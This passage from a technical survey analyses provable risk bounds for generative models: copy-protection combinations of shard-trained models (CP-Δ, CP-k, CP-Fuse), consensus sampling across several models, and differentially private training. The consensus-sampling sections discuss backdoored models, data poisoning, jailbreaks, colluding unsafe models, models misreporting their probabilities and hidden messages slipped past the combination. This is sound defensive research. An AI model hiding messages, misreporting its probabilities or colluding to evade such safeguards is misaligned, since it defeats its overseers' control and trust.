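If a work may occur in up to m examples, m + 1 shards are enough, because at least one shard will contain none of those examples. With more shards, each model trains on a smaller share of the data.

### Taking the minimum

The CP-Δ algorithm (CP stands for copy protection, Δ for the chosen divergence) gives each output the smaller of its two probabilities and then rescales:

p(y) = min(q₁(y), q₂(y)) / Z.

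Here Z, the overlap of the two models, is the sum of the minima over all outputs. The minimum never exceeds q₁(y), so p(y)/q₁(y) is at most 1/Z, and the same holds for q₂. The max-divergence to either model is therefore at most log₂(1/Z).

The overlap is also easy to express as a distance. For every output, |q₁(y) − q₂(y)| equals q₁(y) + q₂(y) − 2 · min(q₁(y), q₂(y)). Summed over all outputs, the left side is twice the total variation and the right side is 2 − 2Z. So Z = 1 − TV(q₁, q₂), and

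k ≤ −log₂(1 − TV(q₁, q₂)).

No combination of the two models can achieve a bound smaller than log₂(1/Z). If a distribution R stays within k bits of both models, then R(y) ≤ 2^k · min(q₁(y), q₂(y)) for every y. Summing over y gives 1 ≤ 2^k · Z, so k ≥ log₂(1/Z). Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) prove a slightly weaker version of this limit in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*

Vyas and colleagues illustrate the method with two protected items, C₁ in the first shard and C₂ in the second. The models trained on these shards, q₁ and q₂, each emit their memorised item half the time and otherwise draw from the same distribution q, which contains neither item. The minimum of q₁ and q₂ is zero at C₁ and C₂, because only one model produces each item, and half of q everywhere else. The overlap is therefore ½, and rescaling gives q, so the combined model emits neither item. Each of its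 outputs is twice as likely as under q₁ or q₂, so k is exactly 1 bit.

The bound is tighter when the models memorise less. If the models differ only because each outputs its own memorised text 1% of the time, the total variation distance between them is 0.01 and k is about 0.0145 bits. The combined model is also within a total variation distance of 0.01 of each original model, so its quality is almost the same as theirs.

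Unlike most differentially private methods, this one adds no noise. It doesn't need to, because NAF limits only how much more likely an output may become. Suppose that each model gives its own memorised item a probability of 10⁻³ and the other model's item 10⁻⁶. Taking the minimum gives both items a probability of about 10⁻⁶, a thousand times lower than in the model that memorised them. A two-sided limit, as in differential privacy, would also restrict how much less likely an output may become, and no distribution could stay within a factor smaller than √1000, or about 32, of both models.

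### The geometric mean

CP-Δ has a second version for KL divergence, which replaces the minimum with a geometric mean:

p(y) = √(q₁(y) · q₂(y)) / Z,

where Z is now the sum of the square roots. For any output, the log ratios log₂(p/q₁) and log₂(p/q₂) add up to 2 · log₂(1/Z). The two KL divergences therefore have the same sum, and since neither can be negative, neither can exceed it.

The geometric mean version of CP-Δ gives no similar bound for a single output. The log ratio of the combined model's probability to one model's can be very large if its log ratio to the other's is very negative, and this happens exactly where the two models disagree most. Suppose q₁ gives a catastrophe a probability of 10⁻⁹, q₂ gives it 1% because it has learned something it should not have, and the two otherwise agree. Both versions of CP-Δ then have k ≈ 0.0145 bits. But the minimum gives the catastrophe a probability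 of 1.01 × 10⁻⁹, while the geometric mean gives it 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, about 3,200 times its probability under q₁.

### Filtering a model trained on everything

Both versions of CP-Δ build on models that have seen only part of the data. CP-k can start from any model, including one trained on all of it, and uses the shard models only as references. It draws an output, computes its likelihood ratio to each reference, and accepts the output if every ratio is at most 2^k. Otherwise it draws again. The hard threshold means that an output just above the limit never appears. Smooth CP-k instead accepts an output y with probability

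min(1, 2^k · q(y)/p(y)),

where p is the starting model and q(y) is the smallest probability that any reference gives y. This is the capped filter of the previous section with several references instead of one.

Both rules redraw after a rejection, which loosens the cap as before. With an acceptance rate of ν, the final bound is k + log₂(1/ν) bits. Vyas and colleagues suggest setting k at the median log ratio, which makes ν one half and adds one bit. Lowering k further rejects more draws, which increases the second term. The acceptance rate also varies from prompt to prompt, so the bound varies even when k is fixed.

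CP-Δ is a special case of smooth CP-k. If smooth CP-k starts from q₁ with k = 0, it accepts each draw with probability min(1, q₂(y)/q₁(y)), and the accepted outputs follow the rescaled minimum exactly. Anyone who can sample from q₁ and compute both probabilities can therefore run CP-Δ on whole texts without summing over all possible texts. The expected number of draws is 1/Z, which is impractically large when q₁ and q₂ overlap little.

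### The experiments of 2023

Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. To CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs, they added many copies of two other images, which together made up about 2% of the data. They put the two images in separate shards. The model trained on all the data reproduced both images, and each model trained on one shard reproduced the added image in its shard.

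The log ratios fell into two clearly separate groups, and the higher group turned out, on inspection, to be copies of the planted images. A threshold of k = 500 separated the groups and rejected 3.5% of samples. None of 2,000 images from the filtered model was a copy.

The formal guarantee is harder to interpret. After the correction for redrawing, the bound is just over 500 bits, so an image may be up to about 2^500 times as likely as under its reference. Vyas and colleagues argue that this may still be meaningful because, by the best estimates of the time, an average CIFAR-10 image has a probability of about 2^−7680, so the probability of an exact copy would stay below 2^−7000. But an infringing image need only be substantially similar, and the set of all similar images has a far higher probability than any one of them. For a catastrophe with a reference probability of 10⁻⁹, or about 2^−30,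 a bound of 500 bits places no limit on the probability. The experiment usefully shows that likelihood ratios can pick out memorised images, but this was mainly due to the clean separation, and the theorem contributed little.

In a second experiment, Vyas and colleagues applied CP-Δ to language models one token at a time. They trained pairs of models on disjoint parts of C4, a large collection of web text.

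| | 125M parameters | 350M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the original models | 3.87 | 3.20 |
| Loss of the minimum | 3.78 | 3.16 |
| Loss of the geometric mean | 3.70 | 3.13 |
| Average k per token, minimum | 0.508 | 0.228 |
| Average k per token, geometric mean | 0.166 | 0.058 |

Both combinations predicted text slightly better than the models they came from, probably because averaging two models cancels some of their errors. For the minimum, the average k was 13% of the next token's entropy (its average unpredictability) for the smaller models and 7% for the larger ones. If every token were average, a 100-token passage would have a k of about 23 bits for the larger models, while the reference would give it a probability of around 2^−320.

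Vyas and colleagues call this a crude interpretation. It is least likely to hold for memorised passages, because one model gives nearly all its probability to a single next word and the other does not, so the two overlap little. The experiment also did not test whether the combined language models copied anything.

### Combining one token at a time

Combining the models token by token takes little computation, because only their next-token distributions need to be compared, but the result can still reproduce memorised text. Suppose q₁ has memorised a passage and gives each next token a probability of 0.99. q₂ was not trained on the passage, but the words are fairly predictable from context, so it gives each one 0.5. The minimum at the memorised token is 0.5, and the minima at all other tokens add up to at most 0.01. After rescaling, the memorised token has a probability of at least 0.98.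 The combination will therefore usually reproduce the next 20 tokens of the passage, although q₂ alone would do so only about once in a million attempts. Each token uses up about one bit of k, and the procedure does not adjust later steps for what earlier tokens used.

Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, address this with CP-Fuse, which takes the text so far into account. For each model it adds two quantities:

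- the log ratio between the combination's probability for the text so far and that model's probability for it
- the KL divergence from the new next-token distribution to that model's next-token distribution.

It then chooses the next-token distribution that minimizes the larger of the two totals. The solution is a weighted version of the geometric mean, q₁^α · q₂^β after rescaling, and a search over a small grid finds the weights α and β.

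If q₁ has given the text so far a higher probability than q₂ has, the new distribution either makes the two models' expected log probabilities for the lengthened text equal or follows q₂ entirely. In the example above, after a few memorised words q₁ has given the text a much higher probability than q₂ has, so CP-Fuse shifts towards q₂, which continues the passage only half the time at each word.

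To test an extreme case, Abad and colleagues split each dataset into two parts of 3,000 examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on each part for 50 epochs, until the models could reproduce their training data verbatim. They then prompted the combined models with the openings of training examples. The table gives the average length, in characters, of the longest 5% of exact copies, averaged over the two parts. MemFree is a filter that blocks any run of ten tokens found in the training data.

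| | Python code | Maths abstracts | Short stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the text | 1,432 | 1,484 | 1,229 |
| MemFree | 161 | 105 | 61 |
| CP-Δ, token by token | 279 | 252 | 34 |
| CP-Fuse | 69 | 52 | 27 |
| Model not trained on the text | 44 | 37 | 24 |

The last row gives the level for the reference model that NAF would use. CP-Fuse comes close to that level, and nearly matches it for stories. A plagiarism detector scored its Python code at 0.03, where 1 means full copying, while CP-Δ and MemFree both scored above 0.95. The protection did not noticeably reduce quality. CP-Fuse solved 47% of the programming problems, against 42% and 43% for the original models, and its stories scored 2.17 out of 5 for fluency, about the same as theirs. However, the original models are not a demanding standard, because they were trained for 50 epochs on 3,000 examples.

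Abad and colleagues used the geometric-mean version of CP-Δ, so the comparison is not evidence against the minimum. Their main results also use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. This puts all the probability on a single text, so likelihood-ratio bounds for sampled text do not apply, although tests with sampling led to the same conclusions. CP-Fuse has no max-divergence bound. It makes the divergence small at each step but does not enforce a limit chosen in advance, and its balancing property concerns expected log probabilities. An output to which one model gives almost no probability can still become much more likely under CP-Fuse.

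Later work has moved away from sharding or kept only part of it. He and colleagues call the need for disjoint shards stringent, and Anchored Decoding does without them. *Redistribute Ensemble Training for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) keeps the shards. It trains a proxy model on each one, merges the proxies, and starts the next round from the merged model. Training takes almost the same total computation as for a single model. This may reduce memorisation, but it gives no likelihood-ratio bound. After the first merge, every proxy starts from weights influenced by all the shards, so for any given work, no model remains that was trained without it.

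### What the training data must satisfy

The proof that two shards are enough assumes that each work occurs in only one of them. If C occurs in both, q₁ and q₂ may each emit it half the time and assign the same probabilities to every other output. Their overlap is then 1 and k is zero, the best possible value, yet the combined model still emits C half the time. So k can be low even when the split has failed to keep a work out of one of the shards.

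Recent measurements suggest that randomly splitting training data in two would often put copies of the same passage in both shards. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined Comma, a language model trained on openly licensed text. When Comma wrote without a prompt, 1,767 of its outputs contained a run of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. The first 50 tokens of these runs occurred a median of 25 times in the data, and only 18% occurred just once. If a developer assigned documents to two shards at random, a passage with two copies would end up in both shards half the time, and one with 25 copies almost always would. Guaranteeing that at least one shard lacked a passage with 25 copies would take 26 shards.

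Grouping duplicates and putting each group in one shard takes far fewer resources, but the developer must first find the duplicates. In 32% of the copied runs, the opening occurred several times but the whole run occurred only once, so a search for identical documents would probably miss many of the repeats. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), count this among the main practical obstacles to NAF, because the developer must handle all similar works as well as exact copies. They cite a study that searched language datasets more thoroughly after their makers said they had removed duplicates, and found some examples repeated more than 60,000 times.

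Copyright makes splitting the data even harder, because one work's protected expression can appear in other works. Elkin-Koren and colleagues give the example of Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince, from which Andy Warhol made 16 portraits. A model trained only on the portraits could reproduce the photograph's original expression. Vyas and colleagues suggest clustering the data by content or author and keeping each cluster together, and they expect approximate clustering to be enough for most works.

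*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) states the condition precisely. It calls a dataset golden if at most one item in it derives from any given copyrighted work. Such a dataset may contain the cover of *Abbey Road* or a parody of that cover, but not both. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and one large enough to pretrain a general-purpose model is hopeless. That would confine the guarantee to smaller jobs such as fine-tuning. A licence doesn't remove the problem, because a properly licensed parody can contain expression that its licence doesn't cover. The same problem affects methods that use an openly licensed model as the reference.

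The shard models must also overlap enough. Language models usually give every text some positive probability, so the minimum exists, but the overlap can be tiny. An overlap of 10⁻⁹ gives a k of about 30 bits, which would allow an event with a reference probability of 10⁻⁹ to become certain. Cohen proves that prompts describing a work's unprotected ideas can produce this kind of failure. Developers can increase the overlap somewhat. Vyas and colleagues used the same random noise in every training run of their diffusion models, which made the models more alike without revealing anything about the images missing from each shard.

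Each shard model is a safe reference only for what its data lacked. In the example with two memorised items, q₂ is a good reference for C₁ but a bad one for C₂. Taking the minimum works because, for every hazard, at least one model was trained on data that lacked it. A backdoor planted in a few documents could meet this condition if all of those documents fall into one shard. The ability to write malicious code does not meet it, because a model can build that ability from ordinary programming knowledge, and any shard large enough to train a useful model contains plenty of that. Kalai and colleagues drop the link to training data and assume directly that some of the models are safe.

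### The legal objection

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object that NAF addresses a question that is not relevant in copyright law. Two authors who independently write the same poem can each hold a copyright in it because neither copied the other. A defendant who did copy from the plaintiff cannot avoid liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied the same thing from somewhere else. Similarly, a model trained on a novel had access to it, and a proof that some other model might have written the same page does not change this.

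Vyas and colleagues consider closeness to an access-free model a stronger guarantee than showing that the output is not substantially similar, but they leave open whether courts will accept it. Cohen concedes that the defence fails. He considers the emphasis on access a distraction and thinks that whatever protection NAF gives comes from making substantially similar outputs unlikely. If he is right, the bound can make such copies rare but helps little in court once one has appeared.

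Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann also doubt that any provable guarantee is possible, because it would require a formal definition of substantial similarity and no accepted one exists. This objection is weaker, because the event bound covers whichever outputs a jury would call similar, even without a formal definition. The guarantee still requires an argument that the reference model rarely produces such outputs.

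Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue more broadly that NAF is both too lenient and too strict as a test of infringement. It is too lenient in cases like the Warhol portraits. It is too strict because copyright law lets people use the facts, ideas and methods in a protected work, and sometimes its original expression, as in a parody. The minimum suppresses anything learned from only one shard, whether or not the law permits its use.

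Choosing more permissive references does not easily solve this. Suppose a developer lets the reference for a song learn from that song so that the combined model can write parodies of it. The references for all other works must then learn from the song too. If even one does not, it gives the parody a very low probability, and the combined model can assign the parody at most 2^k times that probability.

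Cohen agrees with both criticisms but denies that they defeat the project, because he wants a sufficient condition for avoiding infringement, not a replacement for the legal test. A condition that is too strict rules out some lawful outputs but can still be improved. He considers duplicates and derivative works in the training data a more serious problem because they can make the condition too lenient to guarantee anything.

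## What if some of the combined models are unsafe?

CP-Δ's pointwise minimum needs only one good model for each hazard, but a single bad model can stop it from working. Suppose three models can each output a or b, which are harmless, or u, which is unsafe.

| | a | b | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The smallest of the three probabilities is zero for every output, so there is nothing to rescale. Model 3 can't make the combined model output u, but it prevents the combined model from outputting anything else. Kalai and colleagues' consensus sampling handles this case. It combines n models and assumes that at least s of them are safe on the prompt, although nobody knows which.

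### The median distribution

A simple way to limit the influence of a few bad models is to give each output the median of its n probabilities and then rescale. In the example the medians are 0.4, 0.4 and 0, so the combined model produces a and b each half the time and never produces u.

If more than half of the models are safe, the median for any output lies between the lowest and the highest probability that the safe models give it. The median is therefore at most the sum of the safe models' probabilities. The medians of all outputs also add up to at least Δ, the overlap of the safe models. Dividing by their total gives, for any set U of unsafe outputs,

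p(U) ≤ (1/Δ) · Σ pᵢ(U), summed over the safe models.

In the example, Δ is 0.8. If models 1 and 2 each had a 10⁻⁹ chance of producing u, the combined chance would be at most about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, whatever model 3 did.

Kalai and colleagues use the median only as a warm-up, because they know of no efficient way to sample from it. The bound also depends on Δ, which nobody can compute without knowing which models are safe. The guarantee becomes very weak, without any warning, on a prompt where the safe models barely overlap.

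### Consensus sampling

The full algorithm fixes the risk in advance and abstains when it can't find enough agreement:

1. Pick one of the n models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the n models gives y.
3. Return y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these, divided by the average of all n.
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

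With s = 2, the two smallest probabilities for a are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2. All three average 1/3, so the algorithm accepts a with probability 0.2 / (1/3) = 0.6. It accepts b with the same probability. The two smallest probabilities for u are both zero, so the algorithm never accepts u. Two thirds of draws are a or b, so each round succeeds with probability 0.4. The probability that all five rounds fail is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%.

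The proof of the risk bound is short. A round draws y with a probability equal to the average of all n models, and accepts it with a ratio that has this same average as its denominator. The two cancel, so the chance that a round returns y is g(y), the average of the s smallest probabilities. With at most R rounds, the total chance is at most R · g(y). Now choose any s models. Their average probability for y can't be below g(y), because g(y) uses the s smallest. Adding up over the outputs in U gives

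q(U) ≤ R · (average probability of U under the chosen s models).

The inequality holds for any choice of s models, so it holds for the safest s. Kalai and colleagues call this property R-robustness. Abstentions aside, it bounds the max-divergence to the average of the safe models by log₂ R bits, even though nobody can identify that reference.

The safest s models may also differ from one harm to another. If each of three models has its own planted flaw, s = 2 still works, because the other two models don't have that flaw. But all s models must be safe against a given harm. With s = 2, if one model has a risk of 10⁻⁹ and the other 10⁻³, the average is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, so the safer model hardly helps.

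Setting s = 1 gives a version of the pointwise minimum, which always abstains in the example. With s = 3, the method accepts every draw and returns u a third of the time.

The operator must also be able to trust the reported probabilities. Suppose model 3 always produced u but reported a probability of 10⁻⁹ for it, and the safe models actually gave u that probability. The acceptance ratio would then be 1, and each round would return u with probability one third. Kalai and colleagues exclude such misreporting from their analysis. An operator can prevent it by running the models and sampling from their reported next-token probabilities.

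### Disagreement between safe models

How often the algorithm abstains depends on how much the safe models agree. If model 1 were (0.9, 0.1, 0) and model 2 were (0.1, 0.9, 0), both would be as safe as before, but their overlap would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. Each round would then succeed with probability 0.1, so the algorithm would abstain 59% of the time with five rounds. Bringing abstention back down to at most 7.8% would take 25 rounds, which would raise the guaranteed risk multiple from 5 to 25. If the safe models had no outputs in common, the algorithm would always abstain.

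Unsafe models can make abstention more common, but the increase is limited if most of the models are safe. Kalai and colleagues prove that each round then succeeds with probability at least Δ′/s, where Δ′ is the largest overlap among any n − s + 1 of the safe models. In both versions of the example, model 3 already lowers the success rate to this limit.

They also prove that no other way of combining the models achieves a better trade-off if any s of them might be the safe ones. In the example, with unlimited rounds, the method never abstains, and an output is at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as likely as under the average of any two models. Any other distribution that never abstains must give some output a higher probability than this one does. If the two models least likely to produce that output are the safe ones, the multiple exceeds 2.5. Abstaining lowers the multiple in proportion, so with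 five rounds, when the method answers 92.2% of the time, it is about 2.3. The guaranteed multiple of 5 is therefore well above the actual one here. A method with evidence about which models were safe could do better.

### Hidden messages

R-robustness also limits how much information an unsafe model can hide in a response. Kalai and colleagues show that the algorithm behaves exactly as if it had first drawn R outputs from the average of the safe models. The unsafe models affect only which of these outputs it returns, or whether it returns none. That leaves R + 1 possibilities, so the unsafe models can add at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 2.6 bits for R = 5.

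A four-digit PIN takes about 13 bits to encode. If the safe models' outputs decoded to the right PIN by chance once in 10,000 times, the combined output would do so at most five times in 10,000. This holds even if nobody knows the encoding. The bound applies to a single response, and leakage can build up over repeated prompts.

### Removing the abstentions

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, object that an algorithm that often abstains is of little use. Their Reliable Consensus Sampling runs the same R rounds but records every rejected output and its acceptance probability. If all rounds fail, it takes up to s of the rejected outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each, it sums the n − s largest probabilities that the models assign to it, then returns the output with the largest sum.

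This always produces an answer, but the guarantee is weaker. If Z is the chance that a round succeeds, the new bound is

q(U) ≤ R · (average risk of the safest s models) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ,

where ρ is the chance that the fallback returns something unsafe. The added term does the same damage as the δ in relaxed differential privacy, since making the safe models safer need not shrink it. Cui and colleagues treat it as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks as R grows. But if the models overlap so little that Z is one in a million, a thousand rounds still leave (1 − Z)^R at 99.9%.

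In the three-model example, consensus sampling never returns u, but the fallback returns it in about 2% of all runs. The fallback starts in 7.8% of runs. It returns u if all five draws were u. It also returns u if four were u and the other was a or b, because the largest probability for u is 1 and the largest for a or b is 0.6.

Cui and colleagues tested both methods on probability distributions built from three Qwen models' outputs on harmful requests. They used perturbed versions to represent the unsafe models. They report a "safe rate", the share of runs that end with a response drawn from a safe model. Subtracting the safe rate and the abstention rate from 100% gives the share of runs that end with a response drawn from an unsafe model.

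| | Consensus sampling: safe model | Consensus sampling: abstained | Consensus sampling: unsafe model | Reliable version: safe model | Reliable version: unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half unsafe | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.4% | 83.0% | 15.6% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The safe rate rises sharply, but it counts abstentions as failures. With an unsafe minority, responses from unsafe models more than double as a share of all outcomes, including abstentions. Of the responses given, 83% come from safe models with the new method, against 72% with the original. However, the source of a response is a poor measure of harm. A response drawn from an unsafe model may be one that the safe models would also have produced, and consensus sampling accepts it for that reason.

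Cui and colleagues add a feedback procedure that removes a model if it gave the highest probability to a response that someone later judges unsafe. About 90% of the models it flagged were unsafe. This could help with visible harms, but not with a hidden message or vulnerability that nobody ever recognises, which is the case that consensus sampling was meant for.

### Are s models safe on the same prompt?

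The theorem assumes that s of the n models are safe on the given prompt. This is most plausible when the flaw was planted in a single model. To get a backdoor past consensus sampling, an attacker must plant the same one in more than n − s models. With five models and s = 3, that means three models, perhaps at three different companies.

The attacker may have an easier route through shared data. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, reviews how separately built models can fail together. They may share training text, an ancestor model or similar safety training, and using different vendors removes only part of this overlap. Earlier work he cites showed that poisoning web-scale datasets is practical at modest cost, so one set of poisoned pages could reach several models.

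The method is less suited to preventing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Kalai and colleagues concede that "universal" jailbreaks often work on many models, however they were trained. In a talk on the method, Adam Kalai guessed that today's models might have a 5% chance of being jailbroken, and said that multiplying this by 10 gives a guarantee that isn't very useful. He thinks the method is more promising for preventing harms that an aligned model would almost never cause, such as hidden messages.

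Shared failures can matter more than each model's own failure rate. Let f₁(x) and f₂(x) be the chances that two models fail on prompt x. If their failures are independent once the prompt is fixed, the chance that both fail on a random prompt is

(average of f₁) · (average of f₂) + Cov(f₁, f₂).

The covariance is positive if the same prompts are hard for both. Ghanem takes this formula from research on independently written software and applies it to a model that writes flawed code and a checker that misses the flaw. Suppose consensus sampling combines three models with s = 2, and each model is unsafe on 1% of prompts. Two or more models are then unsafe on about 3 prompts in 10,000 if the failures are independent, but on 100 in 10,000 if all three fail on the same prompts.

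Language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

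Checking models in pairs doesn't show how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that groups with the same individual error rates and pairwise correlations can differ in how often every member is wrong. Among 67 models from 21 providers, all were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 problems the estimate is rough, and errors in the answer key would look the same as shared failures. Still, an operator who picks models for their low pairwise correlation may overestimate how much protection combining them gives. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), counting providers or model families is no substitute for checking shared failures either.

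These studies mostly count wrong answers, and a wrong answer on a law exam has a different cause from a secret message. They therefore provide little evidence about deliberate sabotage by one model, but they are more relevant to accidental harm. In medicine, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that many of the high-risk errors of three-model ensembles were unanimous. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, in which at least 62% were vulnerable and the models made broadly the same mistakes. Consensus sampling might block a vulnerability that only one model was made to insert, but it will readily let through one that most models tend to write.

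Choosing more varied models makes shared failures less likely but tends to reduce overlap, which increases abstention. Running one model under several system instructions should increase overlap, but the copies all share any flaw in the weights. Kalai and colleagues suggest letting a small model write every answer, with hints from several larger ones. They think a small model is unlikely to insert harms that are hard to detect, and the answers' shared style should increase overlap. Safety then depends heavily on the small model, since a flaw in it would affect every version of the answer.

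## What does differentially private training bound?

Differentially private (DP) training limits how much any single training record can influence a model, so a harm that depends on one record stays about as rare as it would have been without that record. DP training needs only one model, unlike methods that combine several, which give little protection against a flaw that most of the models share.

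Training is random, because the starting weights and the order of the data usually vary from run to run. A training procedure T therefore turns a dataset D into a probability distribution over models, T(D). The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[T(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set S of models and every two datasets D and D′ that differ by one added or removed record.

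With δ = 0, this is the event bound applied to trained models instead of outputs, so the max-divergence from T(D) to T(D′) is at most ε nats. Either dataset may contain the extra record, so the same limit applies from T(D′) to T(D). With ε = 2, adding a record can multiply or divide the probability of any set of models by at most e² ≈ 7.4. Privacy needs both limits, since an output that stops appearing can reveal as much as one that starts appearing. The limit on decreases can also work against safety, because it restricts how much one good record can reduce the probability of a harm.

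### Adding noise to training

The standard method is DP-SGD, a private version of stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, set it out as follows:

1. Pick a random batch, including each record independently with a small probability q.
2. For each record in the batch, compute the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to the weights that the record calls for.
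3. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the expected batch size.
5. Update the weights with the result, add the step's privacy cost to a running total, and repeat.

Clipping ensures that one record can move the sum by at most C, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. The final weights depend on the data only through these noisy sums. Later processing of the weights cannot increase the divergence.

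The privacy loss of a step is the log likelihood ratio of its noisy sum with and without the record. Abadi and colleagues track the moments of this quantity, or equivalently Rényi divergences of several orders. They add these up over all steps and convert the total once, at the end, to an ε for a chosen δ. For 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this method gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier theorem gives 9.34.

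With Gaussian noise, δ must be greater than zero because the log likelihood ratio is unbounded. If the record was in the batch, the ratio is (x − ½)/σ², where x is the noisy sum in units of C, measured along the direction in which the record shifts it. With σ = 4, the ratio is only 0.22 at one standard deviation, but it reaches 2 at about eight and has no upper limit. Laplace noise would keep the ratio bounded, but as Mironov explains, its scale must match the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates instead of the Euclidean length of the change. For a model with a billion parameters, that sum can be about 32,000 times the length.

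### Events rarer than δ

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) used DP-SGD for the entire pretraining of a one-billion-parameter language model, with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. This δ is small enough for the guarantee to be useful for a catastrophe that has probability 10⁻⁹ when a given record is left out of training, because including the record can raise that probability to at most 7.5 × 10⁻⁹. For much rarer events, δ makes up most of the limit.

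Part of this weakness comes from summarising the procedure with a single (ε, δ) pair. A DP procedure satisfies a different δ for every ε, and *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a trade-off curve equivalent to the full set of pairs. For each false-alarm rate, the curve gives the lowest possible miss rate for an observer testing whether a record was in the data. If the "alarm" is a catastrophe, the same curve gives the highest possible probability of the catastrophe with the record for each probability without it.

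For a single release with Gaussian noise, an event that has probability q without the record has probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + μ) with it. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and μ is the shift that the record causes, in standard deviations of the noise. A μ of about 0.33 matches VaultGemma's ε and δ. The table gives the limits as multiples of q.

| Probability without the record | Limit from ε = 2, δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Limit from the Gaussian curve |
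|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| 10⁻¹² | 117 | 10 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 110,000 | 14 |

The curve for VaultGemma's 100,000 training steps would be somewhat different, but the example shows how much information a single pair can leave out. The multiple still has no upper limit, but it grows gradually, so a developer who cares about rare events should publish the whole curve.

### The model trained without the record

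The reference in a DP guarantee is the distribution over models that the same procedure would produce from the same data minus one record, so each record has its own reference. Developers normally don't train any of these reference models, so nobody can test them. Their only known advantage is that each was trained without one record; they are not human demonstrators or models that anyone has vetted.

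Differentially private (DP) training limits harms that depend on a single record, such as one person's phone number or one planted document. It does not protect against a harmful skill that a model can learn from the rest of the data. For example, if 1,000 web pages explain how to break into a certain kind of bank server, a model trained on 999 of them can probably do it, so DP allows a model trained on all 1,000 to do it as well.

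Near access-freeness also compares a model with one trained without a piece of data, but it restricts only outputs. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a model whose weights contain its entire training set. This model completely violates DP, but it could be near access-free if it never output anything resembling the protected works.

### One training run

The probabilities in the DP definition are averages over the randomness of training, but a developer usually deploys a single trained model. Let p_θ(B) be the probability that a model θ produces an output in the set B on a fixed prompt. Drawing an output from a model is a form of processing, so DP also bounds the average over models:

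average of p_θ(B) with the record ≤ e^ε · (average of p_θ(B) without it) + δ.

An individual model can exceed this limit, but Markov's inequality limits how often that happens. It states that a non-negative quantity can be t or more times its average in at most a fraction 1/t of cases. Suppose that ε = 2, δ is negligible, and the average probability without the record is 10⁻⁹. The average with the record is then at most 7.4 × 10⁻⁹, so at most one training run in 1,000 gives a model with a probability of 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ or more. This bound cannot be improved without further information, because the average would be exactly 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ if one run in 1,000 gave a model with a probability of 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ and the other 999 gave models that never produce the catastrophe.

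The guarantee is more useful if we know how often the reference runs produce dangerous models. Let S be the set of models that cause the catastrophe with a probability above 10⁻⁶. If training without the record yields a model in S once in a million runs, training with it yields one at most about 7.4 times in a million. But nobody can establish the once-in-a-million rate by experiment when a single run costs millions of dollars. The capped filter and CP-Δ avoid this problem because their bounds apply to the particular models in use.

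### Many records

If m records change instead of one, the max-divergence limit grows from ε to mε. This property, called group privacy, holds because the records can be changed one at a time, and each change adds ε to the limit. The additive term also grows, from δ to δ · (e^(mε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The guarantee therefore weakens exponentially with the number of records. For ε = 2 and an event with a reference probability of 10⁻⁹, ten records raise the limit on the event's probability to about one half. Eleven raise it above 1, so it no longer restricts anything. If an attacker plants 250 documents, each counting as one record, the limit is e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷, times the reference probability.

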